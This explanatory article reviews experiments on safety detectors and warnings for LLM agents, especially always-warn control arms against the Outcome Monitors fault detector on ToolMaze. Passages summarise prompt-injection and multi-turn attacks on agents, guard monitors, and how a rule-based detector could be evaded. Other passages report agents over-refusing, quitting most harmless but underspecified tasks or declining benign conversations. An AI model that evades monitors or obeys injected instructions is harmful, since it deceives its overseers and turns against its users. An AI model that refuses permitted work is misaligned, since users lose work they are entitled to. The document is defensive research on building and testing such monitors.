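# Always-Warn Controls in Experiments on Safety Detectors for AI Agents

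## Detectors, warnings and the arms of an agent experiment

An always-warn control is a condition in an experiment on a warning system for AI agents. The system under test checks what an agent's tools return and attaches a warning when something looks wrong. In the control, every tool result carries the warning. Experimenters add this condition to find out how much of the system's benefit comes from warning at the right moment and how much would come from warning all the time. To see why the outcome is easy to misread, one needs to know how a warning enters an agent's work and what the experimenters count.

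### How a warning reaches an agent

In this literature, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. The model writes a request, such as one for the price of a stock. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the request and returns the output to the model as text. The model then writes its next request or its final answer. An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task, and a tool result is what a tool returns after one call. An episode usually contains several tool results.

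Everything passes through the harness, so it is the natural place for a check. Anthropic documents two points for checks in its coding agent, Claude Code. Code that runs before a tool call can block or modify the call, and code that runs afterwards receives the result. In Anthropic's example of a block, the agent asks to delete a directory, a short script detects the dangerous command and denies it, and the agent carries on with the directory still in place.

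A warning is weaker than withholding a tool result, because it leaves the result in place and adds text. The agent may then check the result, try another tool or ignore the warning. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to count records in a catalogue whose server sometimes ignored part of the query and returned a plausible wrong number. The harness could detect the error by checking whether the records that met a condition and the records that failed it added up to the total. With no guard, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of the faulted episodes. Attaching the failed check as a warning reduced this to 70.1%. Withholding the number and refusing unverified answers reduced it to 1.7%, but the agents then mostly replied that the count could not be determined,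 and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%.

So a detector can be right while its warning has almost no effect. An experiment on warnings therefore has to measure both how often the detector fires and what the agent goes on to achieve.

### The running example: Outcome Monitors

The main experiment on always-warn controls is in *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026). Its system targets silent faults, which are tool results that arrive in the expected format but have the wrong content, such as a negative price or a cached error page. Unlike a timeout, a silent fault isn't reported as an error, so the agent may base the rest of its work on it.

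The detector is a set of rules about what each tool normally returns, which Panthi and Abdelfattah extract automatically from clean runs. For example, if a flight tool has always repeated the flight number from the request, that becomes a rule. Other rules require a price to be positive, a field to hold a number, or two fields to keep a fixed linear relation. A rule enters the set only if it held in every training example and there were enough examples of its kind. The detector is tested on each task using only rules extracted from runs of other tasks. This procedure extracts 15,041 rules from 400 clean runs in under two seconds, without calling a language model.

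When a result breaks a rule, the harness passes it on unchanged with a warning. In one published example, a weather tool returned text in its temperature field, which should hold an integer. The warning marks the result as inconsistent, names the tool and the field, and gives the expected and observed types. A recovery-tool list follows, naming tools that could do the same step, in this case the original weather tool and a second weather provider. The list draws on the benchmark's public tool descriptions, without access to the task's solution. Several later controls replaced the specific message with a fixed sentence, "This result may be unreliable; verify it before relying on it", but kept the recovery-tool list.

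The agent does not have to follow the warning. Across 484 warnings in the main experiment, the agent then called a listed substitute in 48.6% of cases, called some other tool in 33.5%, retried the same tool in 14.0%, and made no further call in the rest.

The tasks come from ToolMaze, a benchmark that Zhu, Ma and colleagues built to test how agents cope with broken tools (*When Tools Fail*, 2026). It has 270 simulated tools, for things like booking flights and converting currencies, and 400 tasks at four levels of complexity. The lowest level, C1, is a straight chain of steps with no alternatives. At C3 the agent can reach the goal by different combinations of tools, and C4 joins several such branches in one task. Each task has a clean version and four faulted versions. The fault is either an open error or a silent one, and it affects either the first call to a tool or every call. Zhu and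 colleagues fixed the false responses in advance, so every model that reaches the fault reads the same corrupted text. The nine kinds of silent corruption include physical impossibilities, contradictory dates and missing fields.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.00% of the clean tasks but only about 6% of the tasks with silent faults. With a system prompt that included a warning that tools may fail and instructions for handling failures, it completed about a quarter of the tasks with silent faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah used this failure-aware prompt in both conditions of their main experiment, so any effect of their warnings is in addition to the effect of the general caution in the prompt.

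All of these faults are malfunctions. Nobody designed them to evade the rules or stands to gain if the agent believes them. Panthi and Abdelfattah exclude adversarial tools from their scope. An attacker who knew the rules could presumably write a false result that satisfied all of them.

### Rates per result and rates per episode

A detector's recall is the share of faulty tool results it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound tool results it flags. In an audit on C3 and C4 tasks, Panthi and Abdelfattah measured a recall of 79.6% and a false-positive rate of 1.39%.

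Neither recall nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports on language models that judge finished agent runs. One judge flagged 45.1% of the runs with silent faults, but it also flagged 33% of the clean runs, so it was less successful than the first figure suggests. Another flagged all 100 clean runs. A detector that flags every run has perfect recall, and an always-warn condition deliberately reproduces that behavior.

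Recall also depends on the faults. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tested faults that were modelled on real production incidents and written by someone who had not seen the detector's rules, recall fell to about 46%. In the record-counting tasks of Dip and colleagues, the same kind of rules fired in 3.5% of faulted episodes and 6.2% of clean ones, so they did not detect the faults. The rules could not catch a wrong count because it is still a positive whole number in the right field.

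The audit figures are rates per tool result, whereas an agent succeeds or fails over a whole episode. Suppose the false-positive rate is *f* and a clean episode contains *n* tool results. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in the episode would be

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The solution paths of C4 tasks average 11 calls. With *f* = 1.39% and *n* = 11, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 14% per episode, ten times the rate per result. The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, which is only an approximation because they tend to cluster on particular tools. Still, a separate run on clean tasks gave a similar rate, with false alarms in 14 of 114 episodes (12.3%). *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes the same accumulation in monitors that judge a chain of reasoning step by step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm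 risk over the whole sequence, as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe run.

For faulted episodes, the corresponding quantity is recall coverage, the share of these episodes in which at least one warning reaches the agent. It can exceed recall because a false alarm elsewhere in the episode also counts as a warning. In an episode with one faulty result and ten sound ones, at the audited rates and again assuming independence, the agent gets no warning with probability 0.204 × 0.9861¹⁰, or about 18%, so recall coverage would be about 82%. A lasting fault often won't raise this further, even though the detector checks it several times. The rules are deterministic and the corrupted text is fixed, so if the detector misses it once, it will generally miss it again when the agent repeats the call.

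In an always-warn condition recall coverage is 100% by construction, provided the agent calls any tool at all.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also report a "coverage" of 94.2%, which is the share of faulty results for which the detector has a learned rule to apply, not the share of episodes that contained a warning. The detector flags 84.5% of the faulty results covered by a rule, which gives a recall of 79.6% over all faulty results (0.942 × 0.845).

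### The headline result, and how paired tests work

For the main experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah drew 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, half from C3 and half from C4, with one-time and lasting faults in equal numbers. Each model ran every task twice, once without the monitor and once with it, and each of these conditions is called an arm. Completion means the agent finished the whole task correctly.

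| Model | No warning | Detector-triggered warning | Wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14/80 | 27/80 | 15 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13/80 | 23/80 | 14 / 4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3/80 | 15/80 | 12 / 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5/80 | 25/80 | 21 / 1 |
| All four | 35/320 | 90/320 | 62 / 7 |

Completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, which the two researchers analysed separately, went from 5/80 to 20/80. These are large gains on hard tasks, though the other four models still failed 230 of their 320 episodes with the monitor.

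The table includes the last column because the comparison is paired, with each task run in both arms. Tasks vary enormously in difficulty, so without pairing, one arm could look better just because it drew easier tasks. Each pair has one of four outcomes: both episodes succeed, both fail, only the warned episode succeeds (a win), or only the unwarned one does (a loss). Pairs in which the two arms agree don't show which arm is better, so the exact McNemar test uses only the wins and losses.

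If the warning made no difference, each such pair would be as likely to be a win as a loss, like a fair coin. With *b* wins and *c* losses, the two-sided p-value, as *EvoUndo* (2026) writes it out, is

*p* = 2 · Pr[*X* ≤ min(*b*, *c*)], where *X* ~ Binomial(*b* + *c*, 0.5),

capped at one. MiniMax M3 had 17 wins and 2 losses. A fair coin tossed 19 times shows at most two tails in 191 of 524,288 equally likely sequences, and doubling that fraction gives *p* = 0.00073, the value that Panthi and Abdelfattah report. There is an older approximation based on the chi-squared distribution, but *NeutronGym* (2026) avoids it as unreliable when wins and losses are few, and prints the counts themselves so that readers can see how few episodes a difference may rest on. That is good practice for agent experiments generally. A gain of five points on 80 tasks is a net difference of four episodes.

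The 320 pairs in the bottom row come from only 80 tasks. A task that suits the warning may produce a win for all four models at once, and counting those wins as independent evidence would overstate the certainty. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore cluster by task. Their significance test adds up the gains on each task across models and randomly flips the sign of each task's total, and they compute the confidence interval by resampling whole tasks. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 11.25 to 23.44 points, well above zero.

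The warnings also seem to help outside the laboratory that designed them. Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on 180 ToolMaze tasks and found that completion under silent faults was 30.5% with Outcome Monitors and 23.2% with a written checklist in the prompt. Their comparison arm differed from the one in the original experiment, so the two gains can't be compared directly.

### The arm that always warns

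The headline result is that a detector-triggered arm, in which a warning appears only when the detector fires, beats an arm with no warning. This comparison does not separate the effect of the warning's timing from the effect of its content. The warning gave the agent a reason for suspicion and a list of other tools to try, which might have helped at any moment. One way to test this is a matched placebo, which delivers the same warning about as often as the detector would, but at results the detector did not flag. Another is the always-warn arm. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran both in a later four-arm study.

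The quantity of interest is the margin, which is completion in the always-warn arm minus completion in the detector-triggered arm, in percentage points. It can be positive even though a constant warning doesn't indicate which result is bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents complete 20% of faulted tasks without warnings, 30% with detector-triggered warnings and 35% with constant ones. The margin is then 5 points in favour of the always-warn arm, which has no detector.

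The detector's apparent gain was 10 points, so counting all 15 points from warnings about faulty results as the benefit of detection would overstate it. An arm that detected nothing did better than the detector arm, but this doesn't show that detection is useless. The constant warning also reached the faulted episodes in which the detector stayed silent, and we can't tell from the comparison so far how the two arms would have fared if the detector had missed nothing.

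## Three readings of a constant warning that beats a detector

In Panthi and Abdelfattah's four-arm study, the constant warning beat the detector. Across two models, agents completed 46 of 114 faulted episodes in the always-warn arm and 33 in the detector-triggered arm, a margin of 11.4 percentage points.

The detector may not be worth the resources it uses. Alternatively, the two arms may differ in so many ways that the margin can't be attributed to any one difference. Or the margin may be real but depend on the sample, because always warning looks best when every task contains a fault.

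### The constant warning as the bar to clear

A detector takes more work to build and run than a constant warning. Somebody has to collect clean runs for it, update its rules as the tools change, and deal with its mistakes. If the detector is itself a language model, it also uses tokens and adds time on every call. So before anyone deploys a detector, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence that it does better than a constant warning, just as one would test an expensive drug against a cheap one and not only against no treatment. On this view, it doesn't much matter why the constant warning does better, because the operator is choosing between two options and one of them got more tasks done.

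The argument would be weak if fixed text had no effect on agents. Two experiments suggest that it does.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated work scenarios in which a second model, playing a user, pressures the agent to take an unsafe shortcut. Each scenario ran twice, once with a prompt that described the agent as trusted to operate independently, and once with a prompt that strictly prohibited actions outside normal operations and added: "You must pay attention to the safety risks of your own actions." A language-model judge rated 47.1% of episodes unsafe on average. For most models, the share was lower with the warning.

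The effect was uneven, though. The two Claude models seldom acted unsafely in either version, so they had little room to improve. The warning also did relatively little for what Jia and colleagues call robustness failures, which include being misled by false information. In one such scenario, the agent closes a building's permit after reading a summary that says all inspections were passed, even though the source records list a fire-safety reinspection as pending. This is close to a silent fault, so a standing warning may compete less well with a detector of silent faults than the overall result suggests. The experiment also compared the warning with a trusting sentence rather than with no sentence at all, so part of the difference may come from the trusting sentence making agents bolder.

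The other experiment tested permission to quit. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, ran 12 models on 144 high-stakes tasks in which the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. For example, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access to a house, but the agent can't be sure which person that is. One prompt allowed the agent to quit. A stricter prompt, written by a researcher who knew nothing about the benchmark, required it to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or lacked the information to act safely. The stricter prompt raised safety by an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03.

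That is a large effect for a paragraph of text, and Bonagiri and colleagues recommend it as a first line of defence that developers can add immediately. But the averages combine very different responses. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score more than doubled, from 1.02 to 2.23. Llama 3.1 8B quit fewer than 1% and became slightly less safe. GPT-4o became much safer, but its helpfulness fell from 1.18 to 0.87. In the published scores, the six proprietary models lost about 0.10 in helpfulness on average and the six open-model configurations gained about 0.04, so the overall loss is tiny partly because these changes offset each other.

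Neither experiment included a detector, so the results make it plausible that fixed text could beat one but don't show that it does. There is also some evidence in favor of detectors. In the main Outcome Monitors experiment, detector-triggered warnings added 17 points on top of the failure-aware prompt.

Some impressive results lack a comparison with a constant warning. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model that inspects each tool call before the harness runs it. When a call looks unsafe, the harness passes the guard's analysis to the agent, which can then change its plan. The paper reports 65% fewer harmful tool calls on average, and about 10% better completion of legitimate tasks under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in outside text.

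The comparison arms were an unguarded agent, a firewall that stops the run when it detects an attack, the same feedback system with other guard models, and the sandwich defence, a standing prompt that places untrusted text between two statements of the instructions. No arm gave the agent feedback on every call. So the gain shows that the whole package beats having no guard. The package also beats the sandwich defence at preventing attacks. With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 56.2% of the time against the unguarded agent, 54.1% with the sandwich defence and 1.2% with the guard's feedback.

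The gain doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from choosing the right calls for feedback. GPT-4o received feedback about once per task, and tasks averaged 3.8 steps. Nobody knows what the agent would have done if the harness had told it to reconsider at every step. It might have avoided nearly all the attacks, or it might also have given up on the user's task.

### The constant warning as a bundle of changes

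Panthi and Abdelfattah call the always-warn comparison "confounded", meaning that the arms differ in more than the factor of interest. They don't judge the detector by the margin they measured.

The always-warn arm differs from the detector arm in several ways. It warns in episodes where the detector gives no warning, and it produces about 600 warnings per model, compared with the detector's 80 to 91. Its warnings also come at different moments, some before the agent has encountered any fault. They continue after the agent has switched to a working tool, so the agent gets a warning about its successful repair. Because every warning includes a list of recovery tools, the agent also receives the names of many more alternative tools.

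Of these differences, wider coverage and more information should help, but repetition might lead the agent to ignore the warnings, and a warning about a good substitute might make it try yet another tool. The margin is the net effect, so a margin of zero wouldn't show that the individual differences had no effect.

Suppose that a constant warning beats a detector by 5 points in each of two invented experiments. In experiment A, the constant warning gains only in the episodes that the detector missed, and the arms do equally well in the rest. That is a reason to improve the detector. In experiment B, the detector misses nothing, but agents in the always-warn arm learn earlier which other tools exist. That is a reason to list the tools in the prompt, which requires neither a detector nor a warning. Someone who saw only the 5-point margin couldn't tell which change to make, and might conclude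 that the best system warns all the time, which neither experiment shows.

This worry matters in practice because the content of a message makes a difference even when its timing is fixed. Mou and colleagues compared a guard's full analysis with a bare safety rating from the same guard, using a Qwen agent and attacks hidden in tool results. Attacks succeeded 86.5% of the time without the guard, 26.0% with the bare rating and 7.0% with the full analysis. Completion of the legitimate tasks stayed at about 52% with the bare rating and rose to 58% with the full analysis. In that experiment, the bare rating accounted for most of the safety gain, but the gain in completed tasks depended entirely on the extra content.

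The effect of constant text also varied between the two quitting prompts, both of which were present in every episode. In the published scores, the bare permission to quit raised safety by about 0.17 on average, less than half the effect of the strict instruction. An always-warn arm therefore tests the particular text the experimenters used, not constant text in general.

Confounding matters even to an operator who only wants the better system, because operators rarely have just two finished systems to choose from. If they did, it seems right that they could take the better one without knowing why it did better. But if the useful ingredient is the list of tools, a permanent list combined with an occasional warning might beat both arms. And if nobody knows what produced the margin, nobody can say whether it would hold with a better detector, or with a set of tools that has no substitutes to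 list.

Attributing a constant warning's advantage to confounding can also excuse a detector too easily. Panthi and Abdelfattah conclude that targeting the warnings greatly reduces their number "without a detected completion loss". But the detector-triggered arm completed 13 fewer episodes than the always-warn arm. By their power calculations, controls of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points. A real loss of 11 points could easily go undetected, so the result doesn't show that the targeted warnings achieve as much as the constant ones.

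### The constant warning as an extreme policy

An always-warn arm flags every fault along with everything else. If every episode in the sample contains a fault, the arm receives full credit for catching faults but only part of the penalty for false alarms. A fairer test would treat constant warning as a policy and judge it on the mix of tasks it would be used on.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, make this kind of argument about requests for a user's approval, which can stop working when they are constant. They note that OpenAI's customisable GPTs ask the user to confirm every tool call. In theory this policy flags every bad call, but they argue that a long series of requests tires users, who then approve bad calls without reading them or abandon the system.

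Their alternative asks only when there is a specific reason. The system labels each piece of text in the agent's history as trustworthy or not and as confidential or not. Before a tool call, a screening step estimates which pieces the call depends on and hides the rest. If the labels permit the call, it runs. Otherwise, the user decides. Suppose the user wants the agent to look up a recipe and buy any special ingredients. The purchase depends on a web page that an attacker could have written, so the system asks first. Without the screening step, the "untrusted" label would spread to everything that came later. The system would then flag so many harmless calls that, like any detector with enough false alarms, it would turn into the policy of constant confirmation it was meant to replace.

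Zhong and colleagues report that the system stopped all targeted attacks on AgentDojo and reduced task completion by about 2%. In separate tests on accidental leaks of private data, the calls it ran without confirmation matched those of an ideal policy in all but one task. It also had higher overall task utility than defences that ask for confirmation every time.

The fatigue argument needs further evidence before it can be applied to agents. A language model doesn't get tired, and experiments would have to measure whether the twentieth identical warning still affects it. The method does apply to agents, since their experiments can also count interruptions as a drawback and include tasks in which nothing is wrong.

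*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers on language models. It studies needless tool calls rather than faults, but it makes a similar comparison between constant and selective text. Its benchmark, When2Tool, mixes easy tasks that a model can mostly solve alone, such as naming the capital of France, with hard ones that need a tool, such as questions about invented places. Each constant policy is a prompt applied to every task. The selective policy uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before it answers and predicts whether it needs a tool. Depending on the prediction, the system starts the model's reply with a fixed sentence stating either that the model can answer unaided or that it needs a tool.

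The table gives changes relative to a neutral prompt, averaged over six models.

| Policy | Tool calls per task | Accuracy, all tasks (points) | Accuracy, easy tasks (points) | Accuracy, hard tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: only if necessary | −0.06 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Prompt: use sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 | −6.3 | −11.1 |
| Prompt: no tools | −0.71 | −28.7 | −18.1 | −41.4 |
| Probe | −0.48 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

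The probe cut tool calls by 38%. The "sparingly" prompt cut almost as many but reduced accuracy about five times as much. Accuracy fell most on hard tasks, where the model needed the tools, so the prompt would have looked considerably better if tested only on easy tasks. A constant warning could also look better than it is if experimenters test it only on faulted tasks, where a warning is always correct.

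These main comparisons don't include an arm that starts every reply with the same sentence. The standing prompts differ from the probe's sentences in both wording and placement, so the result combines the benefit of choosing well with the benefit of a different delivery. Still, the probe's settings come close to the missing arm. With the smallest model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the number of calls from about 2,500 to about 300 over 2,250 tasks. Setting the threshold to either extreme would make every reply begin with the same sentence. These two constant policies could then be compared with every setting in between, with the same wording and placement throughout.

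The averages also hide a case where the constant text won. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 2.0 points under the "sparingly" prompt and fell by 9.8 points with the probe, although the probe saved more calls. The probe's predictions for this model were right on 85% of tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to poor instruction following, since the Llama models partly ignored the opening sentence. So a detector can lose to a constant prompt mainly because of how the system delivers the detector's signal.

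Defenders of a losing detector still need experimental evidence that constant warnings do harm on clean tasks, and the harm may be small. The quitting study didn't measure how often the strict prompt would make an agent abandon an ordinary task, because all of its scenarios were risky ones in which an agent often had good reason to stop.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on three quantities. One is the share of the margin that comes from coverage. Panthi and Abdelfattah report that their detector stayed silent in 9 of the 57 tasks, so only the constant arm gave any warning in those 9. If most of the margin came from those tasks, a detector with better recall should close the gap, and the result would not be an argument against detection itself.

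It is also unclear how much of the constant warning's benefit comes from its content. The researchers' later audit found that the warning also gave agents the names of substitute tools, which they could not have learned from the tool descriptions. If that information accounts for most of the benefit, the natural next step is to give it to every agent and test whether either kind of warning still helps.

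The last question is how much harm a constant warning does when nothing is wrong. The clean-task control in the Outcome Monitors experiments compared no warning with detector-triggered warnings, so it didn't test this. If the harm is close to zero, the case for warning every time becomes strong again, whatever explains the margin. If the harm is substantial, the better policy depends on how often tools fail in real use.

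## How much of the margin comes from recall coverage

In the four-arm study, the nine tasks on which the detector gave no warning probably account for between a tenth and a half of the constant warning's advantage. The range is wide because Panthi and Abdelfattah don't report each arm's results on those tasks, so the share has to be estimated from the study's other figures.

### The four arms

For this study, Panthi and Abdelfattah drew 57 ToolMaze tasks that they had not used in earlier experiments. All came from levels C3 and C4 and contained a silent fault. Nearly equal numbers had one-time and lasting faults. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran every task once in each arm, for 228 episodes per model.

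The three warned arms used the same fixed sentence and recovery-tool list, and differed only in when the harness attached them to a result.

The matched placebo was harder to build because nobody knows in advance where in an episode the detector will fire. The harness therefore ran the detector in this arm too. Each time the detector fired, the harness passed on the suspect result without the warning, then attached the warning to the next result that satisfied the detector's rules. The agent therefore soon received a warning about a result that was probably fine. The harness moved 75 of 77 warnings this way with Flash and 80 of 82 with Pro.

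| Arm | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12/57 | 14/57 | 26/114 |
| Detector-triggered | 16/57 | 17/57 | 33/114 |
| Matched placebo | 17/57 | 15/57 | 32/114 |
| Always-warn | 20/57 | 26/57 | 46/114 |

Only the always-warn arm did significantly better than no warning, gaining 14.0 points on Flash (p = 0.039) and 21.1 points on Pro (p = 0.004). The detector-triggered arm gained 7.0 points on Flash (p = 0.344) and 5.3 on Pro (p = 0.453), and the placebo gained 8.8 points on Flash (p = 0.180) and 1.8 on Pro (p = 1.0). The always-warn arm's margin over the detector-triggered arm is therefore 7.0 points (4 completions) on Flash and 15.8 points (9 completions) on Pro.

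The detector arm gained only 6 points in the four-arm study, surprisingly little given its 17-point gain in the main experiment. In an earlier control on 57 other tasks, agents that received the same fixed sentence when the detector fired completed 43 out of 114 runs. In a separate control on those tasks, agents without warnings completed 27, which suggests a gain of about 14 points. The two counts come from different runs, so the comparison is rough, but the margin might have been much smaller on the earlier tasks.

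The detector issued 80 to 91 warnings per model, or one or two per episode. The constant arm issued ten or eleven per episode, based on a later rerun of the same tasks in which it produced 617 warnings with Flash and 599 with Pro. Compared with no warning, the detector arm gained one completion for roughly every 24 warnings, and the constant arm gained one for every 61.

### A formula for the margin

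Let *k* be the recall coverage. The detector then warns in a share *k* of the faulted episodes and stays silent in the rest.

When the detector is silent, an agent in the detector-triggered arm works exactly as if there were no monitor. The always-warn arm's advantage in these episodes is therefore the full effect of constant warnings compared with none. Call it *s*. In the covered episodes, both arms warn, but the constant arm warns more often and starts at the first tool result. Call the resulting difference in completion *e*. The margin is the average of the two differences, weighted by the size of each group:

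margin = (1 − *k*)*s* + *ke*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector warns in 80% of faulted episodes, and that constant warnings add 25 points in the episodes the detector misses and 5 points in the ones it catches. The always-warn control's margin over the detector is then 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 points. The first term, 5 points, comes from recall coverage and is the most that a detector with perfect recall could remove. The other 4 points would remain because they come from extra warnings in episodes where the detector has already warned.

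This formula and the estimates below don't appear in the Outcome Monitors paper but are arithmetic on its published counts. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar method that is standard for online experiments. In many such experiments, only some users encounter the change, such as a discount shown only to people who open an email. Since the discount can't affect anyone who never sees it, analysts can estimate its effect among those who do and multiply that by their share of all users. By the same reasoning, the detector's gain over no warning equals *k* times its average gain in covered episodes. The always-warn arm needs a second term because it also affects the remaining episodes.

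In the four-arm study, *k* was 84.2% (48/57). The audited error rates predicted about 82%, and in another experiment the detector warned Flash on 83.8% of faulted tasks (67/80). *k* therefore seems fairly stable on ToolMaze.

Coverage includes false alarms. In the test with faults modelled on production incidents, 10 or 11 episodes per model contained a warning about a tool other than the faulty one. A silent detector also hasn't always missed a fault. In 3 to 5 of the 80 episodes per arm in the same test, agents never called the tool that was supposed to fail, so there was no fault for a constant warning to repair.

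### What the nine tasks could have added

Panthi and Abdelfattah give a single count of nine silent tasks, so the estimates assume that these were the same nine for both models. Coverage could then have added at most nine completions per model, or 15.8 points. Reaching that maximum would require agents to fail all nine tasks without a warning and complete all nine with constant warnings.

This ceiling equals the observed margin for Pro and is more than twice the margin for Flash, so coverage could in principle explain the whole margin for both models. For Pro, however, that would require completing every silent task under constant warnings, which is hard to believe because it completed only 26 of all 57 tasks in that arm.

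A more realistic estimate needs a plausible value of *s*, such as the rescue rate in the other Outcome Monitors experiments. This is the share of episodes that failed without the monitor but succeeded with it, and it was between 21.8% and 34.6% in seven of eight comparisons. Applying that range to nine tasks gives two or three completions per model. This estimate favors the coverage explanation, because it assumes that agents would otherwise have failed all nine tasks and that warnings never turned a success into a failure.

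The four-arm study provides two lower estimates. The detector-triggered arm gained a net 4 completions on Flash and 3 on Pro, and apart from chance variation, these gains must come from the 48 tasks where it gave a warning. At those rates, 4/48 and 3/48 per task, warnings on the nine tasks where the detector was silent would add less than one completion on either model. The second estimate uses the constant arm's average gain over no warning, 8/57 per task on Flash and 12/57 on Pro, and assumes that it was the same on silent and covered tasks.

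| Assumed gain on the silent tasks | From coverage, Flash | From coverage, Pro | Remainder, Flash | Remainder, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every silent task rescued | 9.0 | 9.0 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Rescue rate of 34.6% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Rescue rate of 21.8% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Constant arm's average gain | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| Detector's gain per covered task | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

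The table's figures are numbers of completions, and the remainder is the part of the margin that would have to come from the 48 covered tasks. Excluding the first row, coverage accounts for between 1.3 and 6.2 of the two models' combined 13 extra completions.

On Flash, better coverage might account for most of the small margin. On Pro, it leaves 6 to 8 completions unexplained, so constant warnings must have raised completion by 12 to 18 points on tasks where the detector had already warned the agent. Better recall wouldn't remove that advantage. One possible cause of it is the recovery-tool list.

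These estimates all use a rate from other tasks, and the silent tasks may be different. In the test with production-style faults, the detector caught 25 of 30 faults that produced an invalid value but only 6 of 27 that corrupted text inside a plausible string. If the silent tasks contain more faults of the second kind, an agent that follows the warning and inspects the result might find nothing wrong, which would make *s* smaller. But *s* could also be larger, because an agent may notice a negative price without help, so a warning could make more difference when the false value looks normal.

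### Reaching an episode and rescuing it

A detector with perfect coverage can still leave many failures. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called DART against attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking steps. DART reads the agent's internal state after each new message or tool result and adds up how far that state moves in a direction associated with unsafe behavior. When the total passes a threshold, DART inserts a reminder that names the most suspicious step and tells the agent to refuse.

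On one benchmark, DART flagged every attack on six models. With the reminder, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 84% to 25%. On a second benchmark, in which harmful instructions appeared in otherwise ordinary runs, DART flagged 75% of attacks on average, and the success rate fell from 97% to 52%.

Dividing each fall by the share of attacks caught gives an effect of about 60 points per caught attack on both benchmarks. If the reminder worked equally well on the attacks that DART missed, perfect coverage on the second benchmark would lower the success rate by another 15 points, to about 37%. Those 15 points are the formula's (1 − *k*)*s*, with *k* = 0.75 and *s* = 60. The reminder works much better than the ToolMaze warnings, but more than a third of the attacks would still succeed with perfect coverage.

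### Whether extra warnings help

The other unknown, *e*, could be negative if the extra warnings distract the agent. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs of a similar harm from reminders. They paired an agent with a second model that keeps notes on the task and decides at regular intervals whether to remind the agent of something. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 37.6% to 45.9%. In ablations, selective reminders did better than always adding one.

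Wang and colleagues also compared DART with ToolShield, which always keeps a fixed set of safety guidelines in the agent's context. DART flagged every attack on the first benchmark, so *k* was 1 there and coverage can't explain any difference between the systems. On that benchmark, 55% of attacks succeeded with ToolShield and 25% with DART. However, this comparison can't measure *e* because the texts differ too much. ToolShield gives general advice about tools, whereas DART identifies a step and tells the agent to refuse. DART also caused more refusals in harmless conversations, with agents answering 85% of them compared with 91% under ToolShield.

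One of the Outcome Monitors experiments comes somewhat closer to holding coverage fixed. With Flash on the 80 tasks of the main experiment, a simpler detector that used only the tools' published formats issued 166 warnings on 65 tasks, while the usual detector issued 111 on 67. Agents completed 21 tasks with the simpler detector and 25 with the usual one, so more warnings didn't help here, though the difference is small (p = 0.42). The simpler detector offered several recovery options in 12% of its warnings, compared with 92% for the usual detector.

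These results make the large remainder on Pro harder to explain. If repetition alone did nothing or caused slight harm, then either something else in the constant arm helped Pro considerably or chance enlarged the margin.

### The data that would settle the split

Counting each model's completions on the nine silent tasks in both the always-warn arm and the detector-triggered arm would be enough to split the observed margin. The difference between the two counts is the contribution of coverage, and the rest of the margin comes from the covered tasks. For example, if Pro completed five of the nine under constant warnings and two with the detector, coverage would account for three of its nine extra completions.

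The published files contain aggregate results but not individual model responses, so outsiders can't easily make this count. Future experiments could record it by running the detector in every arm, including those that don't use its verdict. Deng and colleagues describe the equivalent for online experiments as counterfactual logging, in which the system records whether a user's experience would have differed in the other arm.

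The classification should come from the detector-triggered arm or the arm without warnings. Until the detector first fires, an agent gets the same text in both arms, so the same tasks are silent in both, apart from chance variation. The always-warn arm is less suitable because a warning on the first result can change which tools the agent calls, and therefore whether it encounters the fault.

Even with perfect records, nine tasks are too few for a precise answer, because a single task changes the estimate of *s* by 11 points. A larger study would be affordable, since all 456 episodes of the four-arm study cost $5.73 at list prices.

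### Did the detector lose completions?

Panthi and Abdelfattah detected no loss of completions from targeting the warnings, but they report no direct test for one. Their tests compare each warned arm with the no-warning arm, and the detector arm with the placebo arm.

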